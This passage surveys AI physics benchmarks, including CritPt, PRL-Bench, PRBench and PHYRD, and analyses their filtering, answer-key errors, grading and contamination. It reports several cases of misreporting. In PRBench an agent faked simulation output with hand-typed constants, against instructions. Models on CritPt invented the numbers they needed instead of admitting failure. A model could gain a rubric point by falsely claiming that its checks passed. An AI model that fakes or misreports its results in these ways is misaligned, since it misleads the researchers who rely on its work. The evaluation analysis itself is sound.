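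*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, also used its developer's own models to select questions. Its open set has 100 Olympiad-style questions and 60 research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that if an internal OpenAI model solved a draft question, the writer had to change it or the team dropped it. They expect this to bias the benchmark against those models, but they don't name the models, so outsiders cannot correct for the bias.

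A problem can pass such a filter without being new. One sample physics problem in FrontierScience is to find where, on the negative side of the axis, a small third body can stay at rest relative to two masses, M₁ and M₂, that circle each other at a distance R. If α is M₂'s share of the total mass, the answer is −R(1 + 5α/12) for small α. This is the standard formula for the Lagrange point L3, and it takes only a few lines to derive. In units where R and the gravitational constant times the total mass are both 1, the outward centrifugal force on a body at a distance 1 + δ from the centre of mass is 1 + δ. M₁ and M₂ pull it inward with forces of about 1 + α − 2δ and α/4, respectively. The outward and inward forces balance when δ = 5α/12.

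Filtering can also make a benchmark too hard, because a problem that no model solves doesn't separate models either. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the eight models in its main table scored between 3% and 13%. Such a benchmark becomes useful only as better models arrive. By contrast, GPT-5.2 already scored 77% and Gemini 3 Pro 76% on FrontierScience's Olympiad set when it was published in January 2026. Chandra and colleagues decided not to filter TheoPhysEval by model failures.

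### Why a rerun scores above zero

The filter for Humanity's Last Exam accepted exact-answer questions only if o1 failed them, but o1 scored 8% when Phan and colleagues tested it on the finished set. Some of this score may come from reviewers' changes to the questions and from guesses on the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the set. Phan and colleagues attribute it mainly to models answering inconsistently.

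The size of this effect depends on the pool. Suppose that, out of 1,000 candidate problems, a model always solves 600, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the last 200. The builder runs the model once on each problem and removes the ones it solves, which are the 600 and about 100 of the uncertain ones. The benchmark then has about 300 problems, all of which the model has failed. But the model still has an even chance of solving 100 of them, so it will score about 50 out of 300, or 17%, on a second run. A new model with the same ability would also score about 17%, which could easily be mistaken for progress from zero.

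Requiring more failures shrinks the effect. If the model has to fail four times, only about 12 or 13 of the uncertain problems remain, and the expected score on a rerun drops to 3%. Using four different models instead shrinks the effect less than this calculation implies, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Phan and colleagues chose not to filter more strictly, and they warn against treating small changes in near-zero scores as progress.

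### How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

A model can also fail a problem because the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate problems have wrong keys and a model solves 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 190 sound problems that the model fails. It also keeps practically all of the 50 faulty ones, because the model is marked correct on those only if it makes the same mistake as the key. Filtering therefore raises the share of faulty problems from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

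A stronger filtering model makes this worse:

| Sound problems the model solves | Sound survivors | Faulty survivors | Faulty share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The assumed 5% is plausible. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

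*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. Overall, 11% of the original labels were wrong, but among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong, the share was 61%. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. These exact rates won't carry over to physics, because deriving a formula is very different from naming the object in a photograph, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

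Guo also found an exception in ImageNet-A, a benchmark of images that an older classifier had failed. About 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. After the filtering, people picked out the clear images, which probably helped. The filter also limited the classifier to 200 of the 1,000 categories, and in Guo's reconstruction this kept the share of wrong labels well below what such a strict filter would normally produce.

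Checking after filtering is efficient because nearly all the faulty problems are now in a much smaller set. In the example above, reviewers would have 240 problems to check instead of 1,000. If they find 40 of the 50 faulty ones, 200 problems remain and the faulty share is back to 5%. But reviewers have to solve each problem as part of the check. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and many of the derivations needed for hard physics questions take longer.

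Phan and colleagues later offered rewards for reported errors and paid for audits. After two rounds, each on a sample of 200 questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. This figure can include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys. It is impossible to tell how much of it the filter caused without a rate for the unfiltered candidates. Ansari and colleagues have since audited the physics questions separately.

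Another option is to check the answers before filtering. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, used four models in sequence to select hard questions and relied on people and the original answer keys to validate them. Of 68,214 manually checked questions, the benchmark kept 3,466. Because so few are kept, the earlier check has to be very accurate. If 1% of the answer keys in the pool were still wrong and the filter kept all of those questions, they would make up about a fifth of the benchmark.

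### What would validate a difficulty label

Three kinds of evidence could show that a label measures difficulty: how long specialists take to solve the problems, how closely experts agree when they rate the same problems independently, and whether models that weren't used to set the labels score lower on the levels labelled harder.

| Benchmark | Human solve times | Independent experts agree on difficulty | Same order for other models |
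|---|---|---|---|
| TPBench | Not reported | Not reported | Yes from level 2 upward; levels 1 and 2 reversed for seven of ten models |
| PhysUniBench | Not reported | Not reported | Yes for open-ended questions; not for multiple-choice with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not reported | Not reported; experts reviewed the answers | No difficulty levels to compare |
| FrontierScience | A target of at least three to five hours for research tasks, not measured | Not reported; experts reviewed the questions | No scores by difficulty level |

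The experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience mainly judged whether questions were clear, correct and suitable. These judgments don't provide a difficulty scale, because two physicists can agree on an answer and still disagree about how hard it was to find. FrontierScience's two sets don't provide one either, because they are scored differently. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions, which need one correct answer, and 25% on the research tasks, which count as solved at seven points out of ten on a marking scheme.

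PhysUniBench has the most data on whether difficulty levels keep their order, with about 400 open-ended questions per level against TPBench's 8 to 14. But a stable order doesn't by itself show that the higher levels contain harder physics, because wrong answer keys make every model fail, and so can diagrams that models in general read badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on PhysUniBench when it received a written caption in place of the diagram, so part of the difficulty for models is reading the diagram. Timing a few physicists on a sample from each level would help separate these causes. They would have no special trouble with the diagrams, and if they repeatedly reached an answer that differed from the key, the key would be the first thing to check.

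## CritPt: unpublished research problems written by physicists

CritPt, released in September 2025, has 71 research challenges written by more than 50 physicists, compared with 11 problems at TPBench's research level. The name is short for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking - Physics Test" and sounds like "critical point". According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the physicists came from over 30 institutions, and Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois led the work. The topics range from the minimal conductivity of graphene to the growth of cell populations.

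Each challenge also has two to four checkpoints, 190 in all. A checkpoint is a smaller question, such as a missing step in a long derivation, a one-dimensional version of the problem or a limiting case.

### From a physicist's research to a challenge

The contributors used their own research to write three kinds of problem. They changed the conditions of a published result to get a different answer, applied a known method to a new system, or asked for an intermediate step that had never appeared in print. The final answers are all unpublished, which rules out item exposure when the problems were written. Source exposure is still possible, because a model may have trained on the paper whose result a contributor changed or whose missing step a contributor supplied. The team's list of the 70 test challenges cites 244 other works, so much of the background is public.

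Each contributor first received an introduction of at least an hour to language models and the design criteria. They then submitted a problem with a full solution, which was often more detailed than a typical journal paper. Contributors and coordinators usually revised each problem at least three times, and the most complex ones up to ten times. They also read models' responses together, looking for ambiguous wording, formatting trouble and loopholes. After that, researchers in closely related areas reviewed the problem, other physicists checked the derivations, and a science writer edited the text. All this took more than 40 hours per challenge on average, or over 2,800 hours in total.

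The team aimed for the difficulty of a warm-up exercise that a supervisor gives a junior graduate student before a real project. This is more concrete than "research level", since most physicists have set or solved such an exercise. It is still a judgement, and one group's warm-up could take a student from another group weeks. The 40 hours don't show how hard a challenge is, because they were spent writing and checking it, and a student might need more or less time to solve it.

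Model failures also influenced the design, but only informally. Contributors had access to leading models throughout the seven-month project, and what they saw the models do changed the design considerably. A physicist who saw a model solve a draft would have had reason to make it harder. The team avoided selecting problems based on any particular model's behaviour, so CritPt has no adversarial filter like the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

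### A worked example: quantum error detection

The team published one challenge with its solution. It comes from quantum computing, where noise easily disturbs the qubits that store information. A suitable code stores two "logical" qubits in four physical ones, so that two parity checks can detect any error on a single qubit. The checks don't show which qubit has the error, so the user has to discard the run instead of repairing it.

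In the challenge, a circuit of five two-qubit gates prepares a particular logical state, with a fifth qubit as an extra check. Each gate fails with probability p, and a failure causes one of 15 equally likely errors. The solver has to find the fidelity of the state in runs that pass every check. Fidelity here means the probability that the state is the right one.

Checkpoints 1 and 2 use an easier circuit in which two gates each entangle a separate pair of qubits. Three of the 15 errors leave a pair unchanged, and the other 12 damage it. The answer to checkpoint 1 is therefore the probability that both pairs are undamaged, (1 − 12p/15)² = (1 − 4p/5)².

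Checkpoint 2 adds the parity checks. The 12 damaging errors fall into three types, each with probability 4p/15, and the checks miss the damage only if both pairs suffer the same type. This happens with probability 3(4p/15)² = 16p²/75. Adding the probability of no damage gives the total probability of passing, 1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75, so the fidelity is

F = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75).

If p is 1%, about 1.6% of the states are wrong before the checks, but only about 0.002% of those that pass.

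Checkpoint 3 is identical to the full challenge, and it needs the same kind of counting for five gates. A single failing gate can cause 75 different errors (15 for each gate). The checks catch 68 of these, and the other seven do no harm. A wrong state can therefore get through only if at least two gates fail. Two gates can fail in 2,250 ways, and 144 of them pass the checks and leave the wrong state. For small p, each has a probability of about (p/15)², so the chance of a wrong state is about 144p²/225 = 16p²/25. The exact answer also has to include three, four and five failures:

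F = 1 − N/D, where

N = (16/25)p² − (128/125)p³ + (2048/3375)p⁴ − (32768/253125)p⁵

D = 1 − (68/15)p + (704/75)p² − (32768/3375)p³ + (253952/50625)p⁴ − (262144/253125)p⁵

The first term of N matches the count of 144, and the 68 in D matches the number of single errors caught. The formula also gives the correct value at p = 15/16, where every gate leaves its two qubits completely random, so the four possible logical states are equally likely and F should be 1/4.

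GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting and without tools, solved checkpoints 1 and 2 in all five attempts but never solved the full challenge. With a code interpreter, it wrote a program to do the counting and solved the challenge in four of five attempts. The other nine models, all without tools, never solved it. The physicist who reviewed the responses found that models without code mostly made up the numbers they needed, and that none of them reported being unable to do the problem.

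### Protection against lookup, guessing and leaks

The problems are meant to have answers that models can't look up, because nobody has published them, and can't easily guess. None of the problems are multiple choice. The answer to the error detection problem, for example, has nine fractional coefficients, and a model that gets any of them wrong gets no credit.

The team also keeps the answers to the 70 test challenges private. A developer tests a model by sending its answers to an online grading server, which returns the share that are correct. The server accepts only complete batches of 70 answers and allows each account ten submissions in 24 hours. In EnvCommons, a third-party implementation of the test, the user runs the model on all 70 challenges, saves the answers as code and submits them together.

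These rules stop developers from reporting only the challenges that suit their model, and they make trial and error slow. A developer could still find out which of its model's answers are right by blanking them out one at a time and checking whether the score drops by 1/70, which would take about a week with one account. This wouldn't reveal the reference solution to any challenge the model had failed. Outside developers also need the questions to run the test, so anyone who solves one can post the solution online, and later models may train on it.

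Keeping the reference solutions private also makes errors in the benchmark harder to find. A physicist outside the team who suspects that a solution is wrong cannot look at it, so the benchmark depends heavily on the team's own review.

### Two-stage answering and the automatic grader

In the original test, the model answers in two stages. It first writes a full solution in ordinary text and mathematics. It then receives a second message with a short Python template and an instruction to copy its final answer into the template without further reasoning. For the error detection challenge, the template is a function that takes p and returns a formula for F. The team separated the stages so that the strict format would not interfere with the derivation.

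A program then runs the code and compares the result with the reference solution in one of three ways:

- For a number, it checks whether the answer falls within a tolerance that the contributor set. If the reference solution is exact, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits.
- For a formula, it uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to test whether the two expressions are equivalent. The team added routines for answers that SymPy's standard simplification cannot handle.
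- For a function, it compares outputs on test cases chosen by physicists, including extreme ones.

If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right. The code normally has 30 seconds to run.

The 12-digit rule can fail a model that did the calculation correctly. If the exact answer is π/4, a model passes by entering π/4 but fails if it integrates numerically and enters 0.78539816, even though eight correct digits would convince almost any physicist that the calculation was right. Models are instructed to give at least 12 digits when they have no exact form. But a model without a code interpreter has to do that arithmetic in text, so some of the benefit of code on CritPt may come from better arithmetic rather than better physics.

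### Results from 2025

The team ran each model five times on the 70 test challenges and on their 187 checkpoints (the other three checkpoints belong to the published example). A challenge counts as consistently solved if at least four of the five attempts are right. The last two columns differ in whether the model had to build on its own earlier answers or received the correct ones. These scores date from September 2025 and are well below those of current models.

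| Model | Challenges, average | Challenges, consistently solved | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 5.7% | 4.3% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 (high) | 1.4% | 0% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

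GPT-5 without tools consistently solved three of the 70 challenges, and no other company's model consistently solved any.

### What the small gain from web search can show

CritPt may well resist retrieval, but the rise from 10.6% to 12.6%, which the team took as confirmation, is weak evidence that it does.

First, the gain from search is too uncertain to call small. The model got 44 of 350 attempts right with search and 37 without. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −3 to +7 points, and 7 points would be a large gain for a model that scored 10.6% without search. Even a small average gain could also come from a few leaks, since two challenges with answers somewhere online could account for all seven extra successes.

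Second, the model may have searched badly. A run with web access used about 343,000 tokens on average, compared with 31,000 with code alone, and most of the difference was text from web pages. The team noticed that GPT-5 often retrieved too much before judging what was relevant. On the error detection challenge, it succeeded in four of five attempts without search but only two of five with it. Five attempts are too few to prove that search did harm, but if search helped on some challenges and hurt on others, the average would hide both effects.

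Third, the model may already have memorised the material it found. Chandra and colleagues also saw only small changes in accuracy when they removed web search and background papers from their agents, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the models had memorised much of the literature. A small gain fits both readings, because search helps little if the model has memorised the paper or if the answer isn't online.

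GPT-5's low score with search is better evidence for the team's view. The model failed 87% of the time even with web access and a code interpreter, so the answers to most challenges were not easy to find, at least for that model. It may still have relied on remembered papers when it succeeded. The result is also weak evidence about newer models, which may search much better.

A control test would strengthen the argument. The team could give the same model problems of similar difficulty whose answers are known to be online. If search raised the score sharply on those problems but hardly at all on CritPt, poor searching would no longer be a good explanation for the small gain on CritPt. To rule out memorization, the team would also need to know which source papers the model had trained on.

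### Errors carried forward and errors within a step

A model can fail a long problem because one early mistake makes the later steps wrong, or because many of the steps are too hard. The checkpoint experiment was designed to separate these two causes. The models worked through each challenge's checkpoints in order, within one conversation. In one version they relied on their own earlier answers, and in the other they received the correct answer to each checkpoint before moving on.

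Giving GPT-5 the correct answers to earlier checkpoints raised its score from 15.3% to 20.0%. These averages include the 70 checkpoints that come first in a challenge and so have no earlier answer to correct. On the other 117, the gain averages about 7.5 percentage points. Errors carried forward therefore lowered GPT-5's score, but most of the difficulty was within individual checkpoints, since it still failed 80% of them when every earlier answer was correct.

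The experiment measures the effect of carried errors imperfectly. A correct answer can also act as a hint, as the team acknowledged, because it shows the form of the result and the conventions behind it. Some of the 4.7 points may therefore have nothing to do with earlier mistakes. But an answer without its derivation may not correct a mistaken method, and if the model uses that method again in the next checkpoint, the experiment would understate the effect of carried errors.

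Some checkpoints also don't depend on the previous answer. In the error detection challenge, checkpoint 3 has a different circuit from checkpoint 2, so the earlier formula isn't needed. Checkpoint 3 is harder because it requires a larger count. GPT-5 without code got checkpoint 2 right every time and checkpoint 3 wrong every time, whether or not it was given the correct answer to checkpoint 2.

GPT-5's successes also seem to have been concentrated in certain challenges. With 2.7 checkpoints per challenge and a 20% chance of solving each, the qⁿ formula predicts that it would solve about 1% of full challenges, but it solved 5.7%. This comparison is rough because a full challenge doesn't always require every checkpoint.

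### Scores since 2025

The team wrote in 2025 that CritPt might withstand new generations of models for a substantial time. The top score without tools has since risen about sixfold in 14 months.

| Model | Date of score | Score on the original CritPt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | September 2025 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Early 2026 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 32.3% |
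| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 35.7% |

All but the first of these scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hosts the public leaderboard. When the leaderboard opened, The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first and GPT-5.1 second with 4.9%. The latest figure is from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, where Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places: 35.7% at its second-highest reasoning setting, 35.4% at the highest and 32.9% at the third-highest. The first two are practically tied, since one correct answer over five runs of 70 challenges is worth 0.3 points. The company runs the original challenges without an agent harness (software that lets a model use tools over many turns), so the fair comparison is with GPT-5's 5.7%, not its 12.6%.

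Scores seem to have levelled off at around a third. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, noted that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.2 is only a few points ahead. The unsolved challenges may be much harder than the others, or they may contain defects that make every model lose points. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported that after experts repaired or removed flawed challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the remaining 54 in at least one of four attempts.

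The CritPt team has since released a revised set, CritPt v2, which corrects errors and underspecified statements. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs it by giving the model a code interpreter, no internet access and up to 50 turns. The model submits its derivation and answer together, so there is no separate formatting stage. In November 2026, the company adopted the CritPt team's improvements to the grader and regraded every model on v2.

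When v2 came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43%. No model has scored that high on the original set. Some of this improvement may come from the code interpreter rather than the corrections.

Artificial Analysis excludes those 30 challenges from its overall index of model ability and uses only the other 40, the hard subset. This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, so any faulty challenges left in v2 probably make up a larger share of the hard subset than of the full set. The filter also lowers scores. A model that always solves the 30 easier challenges and 12 of the other 40 scores 60% on the full set but 30% on the hard subset, so a low score on the subset does not show that models have got worse since the original test.

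## PRL-Bench: turning 100 recent journal papers into problems

CritPt's contributors and reviewers spent more than 2,800 hours on 71 challenges. Starting from a published paper takes less work, because its authors have already found a question worth answering and got their answer past referees. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, April 2026) turned 100 papers from *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, into research tasks.

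### From paper to task

The papers appeared between August 2025 and March 2026 and cover astrophysics, condensed matter, high-energy physics, quantum information and statistical physics. The team kept papers that rest on derivation or numerical calculation. It excluded papers that were mainly experimental or needed large datasets, heavy computing or specialised simulation software.

More than ten experts helped convert the papers into tasks, and experts also cross-checked the tasks. Each task has a motivation, several subtasks, reference answers, a detailed solution and a rubric that gives separate points for intermediate results or insights. The task states the goal but leaves the solver to choose the method. Zhang, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks give more background than a researcher would have, because each question must have only one correct answer. They also acknowledge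 that solvers never have to test and reject a wrong hypothesis.

The subtasks mostly don't build on one another, so a model that makes an early mistake loses only the points for that subtask. Suppose a task has four equal subtasks and a model has a 60% chance of doing each one correctly. Its expected score is 60% if the subtasks are independent, but about 33% if each needs the previous answer, since (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴)/4 ≈ 0.33. The chance of completing the whole task is 13% in both cases. A PRL-Bench score of 44 means a model earned 44% of the available credit, but the share of papers it could have worked through from start to finish may be far lower.

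### The tensor-network task

The sample task in the PRL-Bench paper comes from lattice gauge theory, which studies forces such as those between quarks by replacing space with a grid. Matter sits on the grid's sites and the force field on the links between them. A version of Gauss's law relates the field around each site to the charge there. Listing every amplitude of the quantum state quickly becomes impossible as the grid grows, so a tensor network stores the state approximately, as a web of small arrays. The bond dimension, D, limits the size of the arrays and therefore the accuracy.

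| Subtask | What the solver has to find | Points listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Field with three values per link, 5×5 grid | First and second derivatives of the ground-state energy with respect to the coupling g | 2 |
| 2. Field with two values per link, 6×6 grid | The squares of two observables, D_x and D_y, and the symmetry that relates them | 3 |
| 3. Two-valued field with matter, 4×4 grid | The energy of a central block | 1 |
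| 4. Evolution in time, 6×6 grid | The total energy and the field around one small square at each of three times, plus two insights | 8 |

A model can earn two of the points without running a simulation. Turning the grid by 90 degrees swaps its two directions, so the squares in subtask 2 must be equal. In subtask 4, the solver disturbs the field in one place and lets it evolve under fixed laws, so the energy stays constant. The reference energy is −34.64316 at all three times, so a model that calculates it once can earn three points for the number and a fourth for recognising conservation, twice the total for both derivatives in subtask 1.

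The points are also inconsistent. The heading of subtask 4 gives it 5 points, but its listed items add up to 8. A model that solves only the other three subtasks gets 6 points, which is 55% of the total if subtask 4 is worth 5 points and 43% if it is worth 8.

The task also leaves out information the solver needs. It names the three terms of the Hamiltonian (the formula for the energy) without writing them out, so the solver can't tell how g enters. It doesn't say where the disturbance in subtask 4 starts. Subtask 3 refers to the central 3×3 part of a 4×4 grid, but the central block is 2×2 sites. Someone who knows the source paper could probably fill these gaps without guessing, so the vague wording makes having seen the paper more of an advantage.

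A solver who guesses correctly may not need a tensor network. Once Gauss's law is imposed, the two-valued field on a 6×6 grid of sites has one free variable for each of its 25 small squares. The full state therefore has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) amplitudes, few enough for an ordinary computer to handle exactly. The three-valued field on the 5×5 grid has 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) amplitudes.

PRL-Bench allows this freedom of method by design, but it complicates grading. The reference answers to subtask 1 are approximations with D = 6, so an exact calculation would give slightly different numbers. The second derivative is especially sensitive to small errors. If a solver estimates it from energies at g − 0.01, g and g + 0.01, an error of 0.001 in each energy can change the result by up to 40. The reference value is −179.0345184105, and the judge's instructions set no tolerance.

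### Scores and errors in April 2026

Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran six models five times on every task, giving them a code interpreter but no search. GPT-5 compared each response with the reference answers and rubric, then added up the points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 44.27 out of 100, followed by Qwen-3.5-Plus with 40.05. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 37 and 38, and Kimi-K2.5 scored 33.89.

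The paper gives no uncertainty intervals. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for its average over 100 tasks is about ±6 points. That is wider than the gap between Gemini and Qwen, though a task-by-task comparison of the two models would be more precise.

For most of the models, about half the errors were conceptual, meaning the model chose the wrong theory or formula. The share was 47% for GPT-5.4, 51% for Gemini and 56% for Doubao. Calculation errors typically accounted for 20% to 30%, and faulty derivations for 8% to 13%. For Claude, however, 64% of errors were classed as incomplete or unsupported answers, often after repeated attempts at the same derivation.

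Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that models lack knowledge of advanced theory. That may be true, but when a problem leaves a convention undefined and a model guesses it wrong, the mistake could also look like a wrong formula. The judge had to assign a single main error to each subtask, and the paper reports no comparison of the judge's verdicts with experts' grades.

An AI judge's grades can differ substantially from those of experts. *Deep Research in Physical Sciences* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic grades with those of two experts on 196 physics and chemistry answers. The rank correlation was 0.57 for a single AI judge and 0.80 for a pipeline that also used exact matching, fixed rules and code execution. Many PRL-Bench answers are numbers or formulas, which a program could check.

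### New rules, new ranking

A team with some of the same members published more scores in mid-2026, in a revision of Miao, Jin and colleagues (2025), *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*. They estimate that a PhD student in the relevant specialty would need more than six hours to reproduce each task, though they don't report timing anyone. Their main agent system, PhysMaster, explores several candidate solutions and has a critic model review them. The table compares the April scores with those from a basic agent loop and from PhysMaster.

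| Model | April 2026 | Mid-2026, basic agent | Mid-2026, PhysMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 44.8 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 47.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 | 23.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 40.1 | 18.9 | 36.5 |

With the basic agent, which could take at most 50 steps, the two models that led in April came last among these five. The model names are the same, but much of the test changed. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5 as the judge. Rubric items became all-or-nothing and normally carried equal weight, numerical answers got a default tolerance of 5%, and the benchmark added a sixth subfield (atomic, molecular and optical physics).

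The published scores do not show which change mattered most. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the five models to improve with the basic agent, and it was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers. Having another model re-grade the same responses would test this.

The error breakdown also changed. In April, GPT-5.4's most common errors were conceptual. In the revision, 51% of its failures with the basic agent were incomplete answers, and PhysMaster reduced that share to 38%. The April finding that knowledge is the main bottleneck may therefore depend on how the team ran and graded the models. Both sets of scores come from models available by mid-2026 and are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

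Miao and colleagues also published a second sample task, and one of its rubric items is impossible to satisfy. The task concerns electrons in stacked layers of graphene, whose energy bands come in pairs. The solver has to calculate three 2×2 matrices, W₁, W₂ and W₃, that describe how a pair of states changes along three paths. The solver must then verify, within small tolerances, that:

- each matrix satisfies W² = −I, where I is the identity matrix
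- each matrix has determinant −1
- different matrices anticommute, so that W₁W₂ = −W₂W₁

No set of matrices meets all three conditions. If W² = −I, each eigenvalue of W is i or −i. The determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues, so it can be −1 only if they are equal, which makes W either iI or −iI. These matrices commute with everything, so they can't anticommute. The task seems to mix two conventions. The Pauli matrices have determinant −1 but square to +I, while i times a Pauli matrix squares to −I but has determinant +1.

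A model that does this calculation correctly and reports it honestly will fail the item, while a model that only states that all three checks passed may get the point. The judge's instructions make the rubric the sole standard, so the judge is not allowed to correct this error. Both sample tasks have defects that affect scoring, though two tasks are too few to estimate an error rate for the rest.

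### How much protection recent publication gives

A paper is usually available before its journal publication date. Physicists often post a preprint on arXiv at about the time they submit to a journal, and refereeing then takes months. For example, *Physical Review Letters* received *Accurate Ground States of SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory* (Spriggs, Greplova and colleagues, 2026) on October 6, 2025 and published it on March 11, 2026, just over five months later. This paper may not be one of PRL-Bench's sources.

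If every preprint appeared five months before journal publication, a model with a training cutoff at the end of June 2025 could have seen preprints of papers published up to the end of November, which is about half of the period PRL-Bench covers. Going by journal dates alone, the model could not have seen any of the 100 papers.

The graphene task can be traced to *Non-Abelian Chern band in rhombohedral graphene multilayers* (2025), which was on arXiv in August 2025, the first month of PRL-Bench's journal window. A model with a September 2025 training cutoff could have trained on it. The preprint already contains both the symmetry argument needed for the first subtask and the main topological result, a Chern number of 1.

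Miao and colleagues say they adapted tasks instead of copying exact results, to limit leakage. In this case they added numerical settings and checks, but the central conclusions match the paper's, and the task's introduction reveals them. PHYRD, by contrast, changes a paper's conditions so that the published answer no longer holds.

Measuring the protection properly would require the preprint date of each source and the training cutoff of each model, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues give neither. A preprint date before the cutoff would show only that exposure was possible, since developers don't train on every paper and models don't memorise everything they train on. With those dates, the team could also compare each model's accuracy on tasks from papers posted before and after its cutoff, though splitting 100 tasks would leave small groups.

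Disabling search does not stop a model from recalling what it saw in training. Using recent papers offers some protection, but this will weaken over time because the full dataset is online. Models trained after its release may have seen the tasks as well as the papers.

### PRBench: reproducing a paper with the paper in hand

Another way to deal with source exposure is to give every model the source. In each of the 30 tasks in *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent receives a complete physics paper and has to reproduce its numerical results by writing the code from scratch. More than 20 research groups at Peking University supplied the tasks. They chose papers that describe their methods in detail, typically have 5 to 10 figures or tables to reproduce, and need no more than a few hours of computing. Experts first reproduced each paper, so the reference data come from working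 code.

An AI grader with access to the experts' code and data scores each attempt on four measures. The table shows the best result as of March 2026, from GPT-5.3-Codex running in OpenAI's Codex software.

| Measure | Weight | Score | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 5% | 78 | 3.9 |
| Correct code | 30% | 43 | 12.9 |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21 | 12.6 |
| Required files delivered | 5% | 92 | 4.6 |
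| Total | 100% | | 34.0 |

The same model scored 28.5 when run in OpenCode, a different agent program. Full reproduction required a score above 90 on all four measures, and no agent achieved this for any paper.

Reproduction exposes failures that a written derivation can hide. In a task on shaping laser pulses, an agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform. The program ran without an error message but shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the required time window. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced the full equations with a simpler model. The overall binding energies and radii were roughly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. A rubric that rewarded only the right equations and a sensible plan would have given both attempts substantial credit.

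The drawback is that agents no longer have to find the method or the result. They can also see what the results should look like, which makes faking easier. In one task on chains of quantum spins, an agent wrote much of a simulation but never completed its main stage. The agent's plotting scripts then drew decay curves from hand-typed constants instead of using the simulation, although the instructions prohibited this. Some of those curves were wrong by orders of magnitude. An agent could fake results more convincingly by copying values from the paper's figures, so the grader has to inspect the code as well as the data.

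The total score also depends on both physics and software engineering skill. Agents had between 2 and 8 GB of memory, and some ran out because they stored large matrices inefficiently. Such failures matter for using agents in research, but they are poor evidence that a model misunderstands the physics.

A model given the source paper can still rely on its memory and make mistakes as a result. In one PRBench task, the equations in an older paper on quarks were written in terms of the quark mass, with k standing for the string tension, which measures how strongly quarks are bound together. The agent switched to a formulation common in modern software, which uses a parameter κ, and then mistook the paper's k for κ. Qiu, Deng and colleagues attribute the switch to the model's training data.

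## PHYRD: changing a paper's assumptions so that its answer no longer applies

A model that has memorized the source paper of PRL-Bench's graphene task can work toward the published result. *PHYRD*, from October 2026, tries to remove this advantage by changing a condition in the paper. Its 43 Discover problems require working out what follows from the change. Its other 63 problems, called Reproduce, require deriving a published result. Most problems have four or five parts.

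### How a paper becomes a problem

The team builds both kinds of problem with a procedure it calls FormulaForest:

1. The team records the formulas it needs from a paper, along with the meaning of the symbols and the conditions under which each formula holds.
2. It joins the formulas in a graph whose links show which formula follows from which, and under what conditions. It checks the links against the paper and, where necessary, by doing the mathematics, because an equation can come right after another without following from it.
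3. For a Reproduce problem, it picks a published result and works backward to the equations needed to derive it. For a Discover problem, it takes a small part of the graph and changes, for example, an operator, a coupling, a symmetry or a boundary condition. It then lists what changed and what stayed fixed, and works out which of the paper's arguments still hold.
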